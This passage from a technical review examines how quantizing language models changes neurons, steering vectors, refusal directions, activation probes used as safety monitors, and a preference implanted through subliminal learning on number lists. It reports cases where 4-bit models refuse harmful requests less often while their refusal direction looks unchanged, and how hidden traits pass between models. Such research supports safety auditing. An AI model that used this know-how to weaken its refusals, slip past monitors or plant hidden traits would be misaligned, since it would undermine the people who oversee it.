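Two other studies looked at individual neurons in 8-bit and 4-bit models. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (Singh and Sajjad, 2025) used the bitsandbytes library to quantize six models with 2.7 to 7 billion parameters, and examined their first, middle and last layers.

They first counted inactive neurons, defined as those whose activation stayed between −0.1 and 0.1 on every text (or at exactly zero in OPT-6.7B, which uses a different activation function). Quantization hardly changed the counts. In the first layer of OPT-6.7B, 23.35% of neurons were inactive at 16 bits and 23.43% at 4 bits. For Phi-2, the figures were 21.51% and 21.46%. The Llama, Qwen and Mistral models had almost no inactive neurons at any precision, so the test could only have detected an increase in those models.

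Next they counted influential neurons using integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each neuron contributes to a prediction. They called a neuron influential if its score was above 80% of the highest score in its layer for at least one yes-or-no question.

| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 966 | 1,154 | 1,104 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4,693 | 5,100 | 4,942 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1,280 | 1,279 | 1,393 |
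| Qwen2.5-7B | 4,111 | 3,878 | 3,765 |
| Mistral-7B | 1,487 | 1,479 | 1,113 |

The count rose after quantization in the two smallest models and fell in Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Singh and Sajjad suggest that small models compensate for rounding by using more neurons, while larger ones lose some of their richer representations. Five models are too few to establish this pattern, and Llama-2-7B doesn't fit it.

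Llama's 8-bit result also shows that the total can stay nearly the same while the influential neurons change. The total fell only from 1,280 to 1,279, but the first layer had 14 fewer influential neurons, while the middle and last layers had 11 and 2 more. At least 14 neurons must therefore have dropped out and at least 13 others joined. The real turnover could be much larger, because the count would be 100 both times if neurons 1 to 100 were influential before quantization and neurons 101 to 200 were influential afterward.

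In *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, the 2-bit Llama and the original shared only about 18% of their most active 1% of neurons, even though that 1% is the same number of neurons in both models. Someone who has found that a particular neuron stores a fact therefore needs to check that neuron in the quantized copy. Singh and Sajjad don't report whether the same neurons recur.

### Where the losses show up

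Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Through a Compressed Lens*, tested Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on 9,696 factual questions. They scored each neuron by how much it raised the log-probability of the correct answer. They used the lowest score among the top 300 MLP neurons at 16 bits as a threshold, then counted the neurons in the quantized copy that scored above it. The count fell most in the last layers. This is again only a count, so the neurons above the threshold may not be the same ones as at 16 bits.

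The paper concludes that quantization mainly affects the last layers. Its results for total contributions support this for Qwen2.5-7B, where the sharpest loss came in the final two layers. In Llama3-8B, however, the losses came in the middle-to-late layers, and contributions in the final layers rose.

This result is compatible with the finding that Llama's early layers are the most sensitive to 4-bit rounding, because the two studies measure different things. An error can begin in an early layer and show up later, when neurons that produce the answer receive the wrong input. So a drop in the late layers' contributions doesn't show that rounding those layers caused it, and protecting only those layers might not help.

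Wang and colleagues also report that smaller models lose more factual knowledge. Their own figures barely support this.

| Precision and method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 63.3% | 73.1% |
| 4 bits, bitsandbytes | 60.7% | 70.3% |
| 4 bits, AWQ | 60.6% | 70.6% |
| 4 bits, GPTQ | 60.1% | 25.2% |

Both models lost between 2.5 and 2.8 percentage points with bitsandbytes and AWQ, but the larger model lost 48 points with GPTQ. That drop may come from a fault in the evaluation, because GPTQ lowered the same model's accuracy only from 24.7% to 23.3% on a separate test of two-step questions, such as naming the mother of the singer of "Superstition".

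Some of the two-step results are also hard to believe. Llama3-8B answered 4.5% of the questions at 16 bits and 20.9% after GPTQ quantization. For both Qwen models, the 4-bit and 8-bit bitsandbytes results are identical to every printed digit. Until someone repeats these tests, the results are weak evidence that quantization improves factual recall or that bitsandbytes preserves it best.

### Do 3-bit models form a bridge?

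Internally, 3-bit models look much more like 4-bit models than 2-bit ones, as we would expect if 2-bit collapse is a separate kind of failure. With AWQ at 3 bits, Llama's attention patterns stayed close to those of the original model, and the right answer still gained probability in the later layers. The model got 18% of the lost facts right, compared with 28% at 4 bits and none at 2.

Llama's performance on other tasks is less clear-cut. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing gives 25%, it scored 63.4% at 16 bits, 61.4% at 4, 49.1% at 3 and 24.2% at 2. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored 56.8%, 51.3%, 10.2% and 1.0% at the same bit widths. The 3-bit model lost most of its ability at multi-step arithmetic even though quantization partly preserved its main activation directions, so "signal degradation" can still make a model nearly useless for a particular task.

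The same group later ran a much broader comparison, testing 76 quantized models on 11 benchmarks and calculating how much of each original model's score above chance remained after quantization (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026, *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*). The table gives the results for Qwen3 models quantized with GPTQ.

| Bits | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
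| 4 | 70.8% | 80.7% | 95.4% | 95.9% | 98.1% |
| 3 | 30.6% | 44.2% | 72.4% | 81.2% | 87.9% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 3.6% | 2.5% | 2.2% | 8.4% |

The 3-bit results span much of the range between working and broken models. The quantization method matters as much as model size. At 3 bits, Llama-3-8B kept 39% of its performance with RTN, 68% with GPTQ, 73% with AWQ and 89% with SPQR, which keeps the most sensitive weights at higher precision. Larger models held up better at 3 and 4 bits, but not at 2. The 3- and 4-bit results therefore support Wang and colleagues' claim about size, which their own figures did not.

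Zhou and colleagues explain these differences with a continuous measure, the signal-to-noise ratio. For each output of a weight matrix, in decibels,

SNR = M + S − N

where M is the size of the original weights relative to the rounding error, S is how strongly the task's activations excite the original weights, and N is how strongly they excite the error. M falls steadily from 8 bits to 2, while S stays the same and N changes little. There is no sudden break where the errors enter the model.

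Performance can still drop sharply, because later layers may amplify the errors. If each of 32 layers increased the relative error by 5%, the error would grow about fivefold, and at 15% per layer it would grow almost 90-fold. Zhou and colleagues found that larger models amplify errors less, which helps explain the larger models' advantage.

When two versions of a model differed only in bit width, the one with the higher ratio also performed better in 98.3% of 177 comparisons. This fits a gradual decline but doesn't rule out a change in kind, since a model with broken components would also have a low ratio. The strong link between drift and perplexity in *RDQ* doesn't distinguish the two either, because it covers only 3 and 4 bits. The stronger evidence for a distinct collapse is that clean activations and small corrections rescue 4-bit models but not 2-bit ones. That evidence comes from one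 paper, which ran those tests only on models quantized with GPTQ.

### 2-bit models that still work

GPTQ and AWQ round each weight to one of a few levels. At 2 bits there are four levels, so 24 weights have 4²⁴, or about 281 trillion, possible combinations. Vector quantization instead chooses one pattern for a whole block of weights. In *Leech Lattice Vector Quantization for Efficient LLM Compression*, van der Ouderaa, van Baalen and colleagues (2026) use blocks of 24 weights and also have about 281 trillion patterns, but they arrange the patterns so that a typical block has a closer match. This reduces the error without using more memory. They report better 2-bit results than two earlier vector methods, QuIP# and QTIP.

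Even the earlier methods avoid collapse in many models. In *QTIP* (2024), quantizing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 2 bits raised its perplexity from 6.50 to 7.82. Accuracy fell from 51.6% to 45.1% on hard science questions and from 80.0% to 79.0% on a test of everyday physical reasoning. These results include some fine-tuning during quantization, but a version of QTIP also avoided collapse without it, raising Llama 2 7B's perplexity from 5.12 to 6.82. This weakens the claim in *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* that recovery from collapse needs something like fine-tuning, since a better quantizer can prevent the collapse.

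Stronger quantization methods still fail on some models and tasks. With QTIP at 2 bits, Llama 3 70B fell from 86.9% to 35.2% on easy science questions, but only from 85.3% to 83.6% on yes-or-no questions. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B lost only 3 points on the easy science questions.

What a model retains at 2 bits also depends on its size and the quantizer's settings. *Task-Stratified Knowledge Scaling Laws for Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models with fewer than 2 billion parameters collapse at 2 bits on every task. Models with at least 4 billion can keep some abilities, though not reasoning, if the quantizer uses small groups of weights and enough calibration text. The 2-bit Llama in the factual-recall study used groups of 128, so smaller groups might have preserved more of its abilities.

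Whether a format looks safe or broken can also depend on the task. In Q2_K, a nominally 2-bit llama.cpp format, Llama-3.1-8B scored 62.8% on a multiple-choice science test, compared with 64.2% at 8 bits, according to Rababah and colleagues. But *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) tested three Polish-focused models with 7 to 11 billion parameters on using software tools, and found that all three broke down between 3 and 2 bits in the same family of formats. Choosing among given answers is probably easier for a damaged model than writing a correct command.

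EoRA could not repair the GPTQ model, but it does help a 2-bit model that still works. In *Align, Then Correct* (2026), EoRA raised the average score of a Qwen3-4B model quantized with QuIP# from 57.5% to 58.7%, and a newer correction reached 60.1%. Whether a repair works seems to depend more on the state of the model than on the number of bits. The patching, neuron-overlap and activation-direction tests could show whether working 2-bit models still recall facts the way the original model does, but the factual-recall study did not apply them to any of these stronger quantizers.

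Retraining is another way to make 2-bit models work, and it may change them more deeply. In *ParetoQ*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) continued training models with quantized weights. At 3 and 4 bits, the weights moved by 10 to 20%, and the models came close to full-precision accuracy after about 10 billion tokens. At 2 bits and below, the weights moved by about 40%, and accuracy levelled off after about 30 billion tokens without fully recovering. Liu and colleagues suggest that 3-bit and 4-bit models adjust their existing representations while 2-bit models form new ones, though changes in the weights can't prove this. If they are right, a neuron or direction identified in the original model may have no counterpart in the retrained 2-bit copy, even when both give the same answers.

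## Steering and refusal directions in quantized 7 to 9 billion parameter models

A steering vector should withstand rounding better than a single neuron or SAE feature, because it is usually the difference between the average activations on two large sets of texts, such as positive and negative sentences:

v = (average of h(x) over the first set) − (average of h(x) over the second set)

In a quantized copy, each activation becomes h(x) + D(x), where D(x) is the error that rounding causes on text x. The new vector is therefore v plus the difference between the average errors on the two sets. Errors that are the same on every text cancel. If errors vary at random from text to text, their average shrinks as the number of examples grows, and with 256 texts per set it is typically a sixteenth as large as the error on one text. But an error that differs consistently between the two sets changes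 the vector however many examples the researcher uses. This happens, for instance, if rounding weakens a feature that is active only in positive sentences.

The cosine similarity c between the old and new vectors measures how much the direction changed. If both vectors have the same length, the new one has c times that length along the original direction and √(1 − c²) times that length perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part is 14% of the vector's length at a similarity of 0.99 and 33% at 0.945.

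### Sentiment steering at three precisions

In *Steering Under Compression*, Saurav Bhandari and Benjamin Wade computed separate steering vectors for the 16-bit, 8-bit and NF4 versions of four instruction-tuned models: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They steered reasoning length in all four models and sentiment in all but Gemma. During generation, they added the vector at the last token, at one layer near the middle of each model. They repeated every test five times with fresh examples, using the same examples for all three precisions within each repeat.

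The 8-bit vectors had cosine similarities of 0.989 to 0.998 with the 16-bit vectors, and the NF4 vectors had similarities of 0.945 to 0.990. Under NF4, Llama's vectors changed most (similarities of 0.945 to 0.962) and Gemma's least (0.988 to 0.990). The 8-bit and NF4 vectors were always less similar to each other than either was to the 16-bit vector, as we would expect if the two kinds of rounding shift the vector in unrelated directions.

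Similar vectors can still need different strengths. If the NF4 copy responded less to steering, then at equal strength steering would seem to do less harm to its other abilities only because it was doing less overall. Bhandari and Wade therefore compared the versions at equal effect. For each version they found the strength α* at which sentiment had moved a fixed distance, usually half of the largest shift in the 16-bit model. They then calculated

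cost = accuracy without steering − accuracy at α*

on 200 GSM8K problems. They had planned to use MMLU, but its scores stayed flat at every strength. The model answers an MMLU question in a single step, so a vector added at the last token acts only once. When they steered at every position instead, accuracy fell from 80% to 36%, so the flat scores did not mean that steering was harmless.

The table shows the additional performance loss from steering in each quantized version compared with 16 bits, with 90% confidence intervals. Negative values mean that the loss was smaller than at 16 bits.

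| Model | 8-bit | NF4 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.011 (−0.039 to 0.016) | 0.014 (−0.016 to 0.043) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.012 (−0.039 to 0.063) | 0.012 (−0.055 to 0.079) |
| Mistral-7B | −0.024 (−0.070 to 0.022) | −0.080 (−0.135 to −0.024) |
| Combined | −0.010 (−0.026 to 0.007) | −0.017 (−0.067 to 0.033) |

Before the experiment, Bhandari and Wade decided to call two costs equivalent if the whole interval for their difference lay within 0.03 of zero. The combined 8-bit result meets this standard. The combined NF4 result is inconclusive because its interval extends past the margin on both sides. Every single-model result is also inconclusive. These results cover only three of the twelve planned combinations of model and behaviour, so even the 8-bit result is provisional.

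The NF4 average combines models with different results, and Mistral's is misleading because quantization had already cut its accuracy by a third, leaving less for steering to reduce. Without steering, Mistral's GSM8K accuracy fell from 0.545 at 16 bits to 0.480 at 8 bits and 0.365 under NF4. At 16 bits, steering lowered the three models' accuracy by only 2 to 5 points on average, so the choice of quantizer mattered far more for Mistral than steering did. NF4 lowered accuracy much less in the other models, by about 2 points in Llama, 3 in Qwen and 5 in Gemma.

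The quantized versions needed between 0.74 and 1.12 times the 16-bit steering strength for the same effect, with no consistent trend up or down. Reusing the 16-bit strength could therefore steer a quantized model noticeably too hard or slightly too little.

### Reasoning length and the limits of matching effects

Steering changed answer length unevenly at all three precisions. Qwen's median answer grew smoothly from 203 to 258 tokens as the strength rose to 40, but at higher strengths answers ran on toward the 2,048-token limit and then failed altogether. Steering toward shorter answers reduced length by only 12 to 30% before the models abruptly produced nothing. Quantization largely preserved this pattern and the strengths at which output failed, although each median came from only about ten prompts.

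The method of matching effects failed here. In three of the four models, the largest effect was the collapse to empty answers, so half of that effect was partway to collapse. Bhandari and Wade then excluded steering strengths at which more than 10% of answers failed, but they still could not place every run on a usable part of the curve, and they do not claim equivalence for length.

They also steered each version with its own vector and left exchanging vectors between versions to later work, so their results don't show whether a vector computed at 16 bits still works in a quantized copy. The cosine similarities suggest that a researcher who can only fit an NF4 copy in memory will find approximately the direction that the 16-bit model uses, though nobody in the study tested an NF4 vector in the 16-bit model.

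### How similar should two vectors be?

Two vectors from the same unquantized model also differ if they come from different examples. In *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, Pranav Varshney calculated how much. Suppose each set has n texts, and a researcher splits both sets in half and computes a vector from each half. The expected cosine similarity between the two vectors is about

1 / (1 + 4d/(nρ²))

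where d is the number of coordinates and ρ is the distance between the two sets' averages, divided by the typical spread of activations in one coordinate. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Varshney measured ρ for harmful and harmless requests at six depths and found values of 33 to 61. With 256 requests per set, the formula gives similarities of 0.978 to 0.994 with no quantization at all.

Other studies found lower similarity between directions computed from different examples. *RAS* (2026) computed refusal directions from five sets of prompts in one Llama model and found an average similarity of 0.939. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) reports that the similarity between refusal directions from resampled examples stayed above 0.9 in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, but fell to between 0.7 and 0.8 in some layers of Qwen3-8B. NF4 seems to change a steering vector about as much as choosing different examples would,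 though the behaviours differ between these studies.

Bhandari and Wade used the same examples at every precision, so the choice of examples can't explain their lower similarities. Some of the rounding error must have survived the averaging. Varshney tested whether such a change is more than noise. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the refusal direction at 8 bits had a similarity of 0.9999 with the 16-bit one. At 4 bits, the similarity was 0.9647. Directions estimated from two halves of the data within the 4-bit model had an average similarity of 0.9803, with a standard deviation of 0.0052. The 4-bit model's similarity to the 16-bit one was about three standard deviations below that average, so rounding had changed the direction itself and not just made it harder to estimate. This test used 89 requests per set and a simulated quantizer.

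### Using a 16-bit direction in a quantized model

*One Vector or Many?* (Makarov, 2026) steered two smaller models, Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B, to produce less toxic text. It compared steering fitted to the 16-bit models and transferred unchanged to their NF4 copies with steering refitted on the copies' own activations. *Steering Under Compression* did not include this comparison.

The study covers plain steering vectors and a more flexible method based on optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as cheaply as possible. The method first sorts the activations from toxic comments into clusters, and does the same for non-toxic comments. It then matches each toxic cluster with nearby non-toxic ones. The step from the centre of toxic cluster i to the average centre of its matches is a displacement Dᵢ. During generation, the method replaces each token's activation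 h with

h + α(w₁D₁ + w₂D₂ + … + wₖDₖ)

where the weights w add up to 1 and favour the clusters closest to h. Different tokens can therefore receive different pushes. With a single cluster, this "map" is the plain vector. Makarov also proved that the average of the displacements, weighted by cluster size, always equals the plain vector, so a map can act differently only when its weights depart from the cluster sizes.

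The main map had 32 clusters and was fitted on 2,000 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments. Each model then continued 3,000 toxic prompts, and a classifier scored the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 1. Without steering, the 16-bit models averaged 0.167 (Gemma) and 0.213 (Granite). At a steering strength of 3, the plain vector reduced these averages to 0.025 and 0.050, and the map reduced them further. The table shows how much less toxic the continuations were with the map than with a plain vector fitted and used in the same way.

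| Model version and source of the map | Gemma-2-2B | Granite-3.1-2B |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 39% less | 61% less |
| 8-bit, map from 16-bit model | 29% less | 60% less |
| NF4, map from 16-bit model | 46% less | 56% less |
| NF4, refitted map | 36% less | 57% less |

Under NF4, toxicity did not differ significantly between transferred and refitted versions of the plain vector, the main map or a simpler map with four clusters. Even at the upper end of the confidence intervals, transfer would add at most 14% of the toxicity that remains with the plain vector. At a strength of 3, that is about 0.004 on Gemma and 0.007 on Granite, which is small compared with the unsteered scores. Another map left more toxicity when refitted than when transferred in four of six comparisons, but it also changed a lot whenever Makarov refitted it at 16 bits. Makarov generated text with refitted maps only under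 NF4, so the study doesn't compare transfer with refitting at 8 bits.

Quantization changed the plain vectors little, which helps explain why transfer worked. Their cosine similarity with the 16-bit vectors was 0.993 to 0.996 under NF4 and at least 0.9998 at 8 bits. Makarov estimates that the NF4 change was 0.7 to 1.5 times as large as the change from collecting a new set of comments.

The toxicity scores have some weaknesses. The main classifier was trained on the same collection of comments that Makarov used to fit the maps. Two other classifiers confirmed the map's advantage on Granite, but only one did on Gemma, and only at the highest strength. Steering at that strength also raised the text's median perplexity by about a third, even with the plain vector. NF4 made unsteered Granite 12% more toxic, so a steered NF4 copy starts from a higher baseline than the original.

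Directions used to detect a property also seem to transfer to quantized models. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on 16-bit Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B to detect properties such as harmful requests and personal information, then applied them unchanged to quantized copies. The measure was AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Median AUC fell by 0.002 to 0.006, and AUC fell by 0.05 or more in just 1.9% of 840 tests. Fine-tuning lowered AUC much more, with median losses of 0.037 to 0.057.

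One of the quantizers also rounded activations to 8 bits after smoothing. Duan tested this quantizer only on Qwen, where it lowered median AUC by 0.006. This is a rare direct test of an interpretability tool under activation quantization.

AUC depends only on how a probe ranks examples, so it doesn't change when every score shifts by the same amount. In a simulation by Varshney, such a shift left AUC unchanged at 0.804, while accuracy at the old threshold fell from 73.5% to 55.0%. Resetting the threshold recovered 91% of the lost accuracy.

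### The refusal direction in compressed models

Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied the direction associated with refusing harmful requests in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. They computed candidate directions at many layers and token positions by subtracting the average activation on 128 harmless instructions from the average on 128 harmful ones, then chose the candidate that best controlled refusal on separate examples. They repeated this search in each compressed model and compared the result with the original direction.

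| Compression method | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| LLM.int8() | 0.996 | 0.990 |
| AWQ | 0.996 | 0.994 |
| Wanda pruning, general calibration text | 0.539 | 0.902 |
| Wanda pruning, safety calibration text | 0.351 | 0.732 |
| Pruning the smallest weights | 0.337 | not reported |

Every compressed model refused harmless requests when its own refusal direction was added, so the directions still had a causal effect. The best layer and position stayed the same after quantization but usually changed after pruning. Some of the low similarities may therefore come from comparing directions from different places in the model. The only pruned model whose best layer and position did not change also had the highest similarity, 0.902.

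Chhabra and Khalili report using 128 examples per set. Varshney mistakenly says that they don't give this number, and objects that without it a similarity of 0.996 can't be read as preservation. If we put 128 into Varshney's formula and assume that the classes are about as well separated as in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the expected similarity from sampling alone is between 0.967 and 0.987. The similarities for the quantized Llama-2 directions are above that range, so quantization changed the directions less than new examples probably would have. The result may not cover 4-bit models, because Chhabra and Khalili give a compression rate of 50% for every method, which for AWQ would mean 8 bits instead of the usual 4.

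To restore refusal in the pruned models, Chhabra and Khalili edited the attention and MLP output matrices of one layer so that their outputs pointed slightly more along the original model's refusal direction. This usually reduced the share of harmful requests that the models answered. The largest relative reduction was 41%, in a pruned Llama-2 where the number answered fell from 17 of 100 test requests to about 10. In the Llama-2 model pruned by removing its smallest weights, the edit lowered the share from 60% to about 48%, still well above the original model's 16%. Scores on five general benchmarks changed by at most 2 points. Chhabra and Khalili did not apply the edit to quantized models, whose refusal directions had barely moved.

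### Refusal can change while its direction does not

Chhabra and Khalili argue that quantized models are safer than pruned ones because quantization preserves the refusal direction. However, their table of answered requests covers only the original and pruned models, and later studies show that preserving the direction does not guarantee that a model will still refuse.

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested 51 combinations of model and format, with models of up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine of them, refusal of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while measures of answer quality held steady or improved. Mistral-7B's refusal rate fell by 15.9 points with AWQ and 12.3 with GPTQ. In every AWQ and GPTQ model that Kadadekar examined internally, the refusal direction still had a similarity above 0.97 with the 16-bit model's, and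 this similarity did not distinguish the models whose refusal rates had fallen from the others. That comparison included only 17 model versions, so it could have missed a weak relationship.

Averaging can hide quantization error. An error common to all texts cancels out of the steering vector but still shifts every activation. If the error points along the refusal direction, it moves every request closer to refusal or further from it without changing that direction.

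Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, looked for such shifts in models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. At 4 bits, Llama-3.2-3B's rate of compliance with harmful requests fell by 10.3 points, while Qwen2.5-3B's rose by 6.2 points in a different test. Llama also refused more harmless requests with similar wording, so it had not become better at recognising harm. In both models, quantization moved the activations along the refusal direction, consistent with the change in behaviour. But the activations moved about as far in some settings and versions where behaviour did not change, so the movement was a poor predictor of behaviour.

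Kaya also replaced the rounding error with shuffled or random errors of the same size. These had an average effect on compliance close to zero, whereas scaling the real error up or down changed compliance roughly in proportion, so the effect depended on the specific pattern of rounding as well as its size. At half the real error, Llama complied 5.8 points less often, although the likelihood it gave to ordinary text had hardly changed. Another 4-bit format, Q4_K_M from llama.cpp, did not significantly change compliance in either model. *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (2026) reports a similar test with altered rounding errors on a preference that researchers had implanted in Qwen2.5-7B. That preference also shifts at 4 bits, although its internal direction survives.

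## When behaviour shifts but the internal direction stays: an implanted preference in Qwen2.5-7B

Language models increasingly train on text written by other models, and they can pick up traits that the text never mentions. This effect is called subliminal learning. In one demonstration, researchers told a teacher model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. A student copy of the model, trained on those lists, began to favour owls too. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, trace the effect mainly to a single steering vector. Training shifts the student's residual stream in nearly the same direction as the instruction shifted the teacher's. A preference implanted this way is useful for testing quantization because researchers can measure it both in the model's answers and as a direction inside the model.

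### Implanting and measuring the preference

In *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, Masud and Shefa told a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer pandas and had it continue 30,000 number sequences. They kept only clean lists of numbers and trained student models on 7,500 of them, none of which contained the word "panda". They trained control models on lists from a copy without the panda instruction. They used two random seeds and trained one student and one control with each. Training changed the attention and MLP weights but not the final matrix, called the output layer.

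Each model then answered 50 prompts asking for its favourite animal in one word. P is the average probability that the answer begins with "panda". Rounding might make any copy of Qwen name pandas more or less often, so the researchers quantized the controls in the same way and subtracted their result:

net strength = P(student) − average P(controls)

R is the net strength after quantization divided by the net strength at 16 bits, so R = 1 means no change. The table gives the results for both seeds.

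| Version | Controls | Students | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 17.3% | 53.1%, 55.8% | 1.00, 1.00 |
| HQQ, 8-bit | 17.1% | 56.5%, 56.9% | 1.10, 1.03 |
| HQQ, 4-bit | 16.9% | 60.9%, 66.9% | 1.23, 1.30 |
| NF4, 4-bit | 18.1% | 27.9%, 29.5% | 0.27, 0.30 |

At 4 bits, HQQ strengthened the preference, while NF4 removed about 70% of it. Both quantizers used groups of 64 weights and left the output layer at 16 bits, and their rounding errors differed in size by no more than 4%. At 3 bits, HQQ cut even the original model's panda answers from 17% to 3 or 4%. At 2 bits, the model no longer produced valid words, so we can learn little about the preference from these lower settings.

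### The same errors on different weights

To test whether the arrangement of the errors matters, Masud and Shefa shuffled the errors that 4-bit HQQ makes in each model and added them back to the 16-bit weights. Each shuffle moved every error to a different weight in the same group of 64, keeping its size and sign.

| Errors added | Controls | Students | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| HQQ errors, unchanged | 17.5% | 65.2%, 71.6% | 1.33, 1.40 |
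| All signs reversed | 11.8% | 44.0%, 46.5% | 0.90, 0.90 |
| Shuffle 1 | 10.8% | 44.0%, 53.5% | 0.93, 1.11 |
| Shuffle 2 | 16.7% | 25.9%, 25.1% | 0.26, 0.22 |
| Shuffle 3 | 15.8% | 70.2%, 76.8% | 1.52, 1.58 |
| Shuffle 4 | 10.2% | 28.6%, 43.5% | 0.52, 0.86 |

Shuffle 3 strengthened the preference more than HQQ did, and shuffle 2 weakened it slightly more than NF4 did. The four shuffles average 0.88, a small loss. The errors in the first row are higher than in the earlier table because they include the output layer.

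The paper states that the controls barely move, which is true of shuffles 2 and 3. But they fell to between 10 and 12% in three other rows, where rounding evidently affected panda answers in general. The evidence that arrangement matters comes from the two extreme shuffles, where the controls changed by less than two points.

A small example from Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2020), in *Up or Down?*, shows why arrangement can matter. Suppose that errors a and b in two weights raise a model's loss in proportion to

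a² + b² + ab

If both errors are 0.1, the result is 0.03. If one is 0.1 and the other is −0.1, the result is 0.01, a third as large, even though the errors are the same size. Nagel and colleagues also rounded the first layer of an image classifier to 4 bits in 100 random ways, moving each weight to the level just above or just below it. Accuracy averaged 52.1%, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points, and the best version reached 63.1%. Rounding every weight to its nearest level gave 52.3%. Random rounding changes the size of the errors as well as their arrangement, so the panda shuffles are a cleaner test of the effect of arrangement.

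Kaya's work on refusal supports the same conclusion. Reversing the signs of the real rounding error also reversed the estimated change in compliance in both affected models, though neither reversed result was significant on its own. Individual shuffled or random errors moved Llama-3.2-3B's compliance by up to about 7 points, some up and some down. The change also depended on the quantizer. At the same number of bits per weight, AWQ reproduced the change that plain rounding had caused in Qwen2.5-3B, but not the one in Llama.

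### How much the internal measures prove

Masud and Shefa also measured how much of the fine-tuning survived in the weights. If d is the difference between a student's weights and those of the original model, and E(student) and E(original) are the two models' rounding errors, the difference after quantization is

d′ = d + E(student) − E(original)

Their measure is (d′·d)/(d·d), the share of d that remains along its original direction. It was 99.8% under HQQ and 99.4% under NF4.

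This is weaker evidence of preservation than it sounds, because the measure leaves out any change that rounding adds at right angles to d. Suppose the quantizer's levels are 0.01 apart and training raised many weights by 0.0005 each. Most of these weights round to the same level as before, but about one in twenty crosses a boundary and jumps by the full 0.01. The average change is still 0.0005, so the measure gives 100%, but the total difference between the two quantized models is now about 4.5 times as large as d, and most of it comes from rounding. Almost any small change spread over enough weights would score close to 100%.

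The activation measure is more informative. The researchers ran 200 neutral number prompts and averaged the difference between the student's and the original model's activations at layer 14, just before the answer. Under 4-bit HQQ, this vector kept up to 98% of its strength along the 16-bit direction, but its cosine similarity with the 16-bit vector was only about 0.9, lower than the similarities reported for ordinary steering vectors under NF4. At a similarity of 0.9, the component perpendicular to the 16-bit vector is about 44% of the 4-bit vector's length, so quantization added a good deal to the original signal.

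The researchers did not measure this direction under NF4, the quantizer that suppressed the preference. Their evidence that a preference can weaken while its direction survives comes from random noise the same size as HQQ's errors. The noise preserved the direction about as well as HQQ did, but it lowered the students' panda probability in all three draws, by 1 to 22 points.

In another test, rounding only the output layer to 3 bits lowered the students' panda probability to 41 or 42%, while the original model stayed near 17%. The output layer comes last, so every earlier activation was identical to that of the 16-bit student. A probe at layer 14 would have given the same reading, even though the preference had lost about a third of its net strength.

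### How an answer can move while the direction stays

Suppose the model chooses between only two answers, "panda" and one rival. The gap between their logits is the implanted direction's contribution plus that of everything else. If the direction adds 2.0 and everything else adds −1.8, the gap is 0.2 and the probability of "panda" is 55%. Now suppose rounding leaves the direction's 2.0 unchanged but changes the rest.

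| Change in everything else | Logit gap | Probability of "panda" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 55% |
| +0.4 | 0.6 | 65% |
| −1.1 | −0.9 | 29% |

These probabilities are close to those Masud and Shefa observed at 16 bits, under HQQ and under NF4. "Everything else" includes the later layers that read the direction, the logits of rival animals, and any part of the preference that lies outside the measured direction. That last part may be large, because when Blank and colleagues reset a student's activations along its learned direction to the original model's values, the trait's effect on behaviour fell by only a little over half.

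The shift must depend on the student's fine-tuning, because rounding doesn't cause it in every copy of Qwen. If NF4 had also lowered the logit gap by 1.1 in the controls, their panda probability would have dropped from 17% to about 6%, but it was 18%. The student's rounding errors differ from the original model's, with a cosine similarity between the two of 0.88 under HQQ and 0.96 under NF4. This difference may cause the shift, but the experiment doesn't establish whether it does.

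HQQ also did more than make the models surer of their existing answers. It raised the probability of the students' top answer from 70% to 81% and reduced the uncertainty of their answers three to four times as much as it did for the models without the preference.

### A preference taught openly

Masud and Shefa trained two more students on ordinary answers that all mentioned pandas, written by the teacher with the panda preference. The students' panda probability reached 98% within 20 training steps, so the researchers used a version saved at step 9, when it was about 51%, close to that of the number-trained students.

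| How the students learned | R under the quantizers | R with rearranged HQQ errors |
|---|---|---|
| Number lists | 0.27 to 1.40 | 0.22 to 1.58 |
| Text about pandas | 0.98 to 1.19 | 0.64 to 1.02 |

Under NF4, the openly taught preference kept its full strength, with R at 1.04 and 0.98. Across all the tested quantizers, its strength varied over a range about five times narrower than the hidden preference's. But rearranging the errors usually weakened it, in one case by 36%.

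The paper calls the volatility unique to subliminal training in one place, but elsewhere says the experiment can't show this. The number-trained students went through 342 training steps instead of 9, and their weights changed more. A larger weight change might make a preference sensitive to rounding, however the model learned it. The study also covers only one model, one harmless trait, two seeds and the first token of short answers. The two seeds agree closely under both quantizers, so the contrast between HQQ and NF4 is probably real for this model. It is unknown how often other fine-tuned traits behave this way.

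### Changed answers behind a stable average

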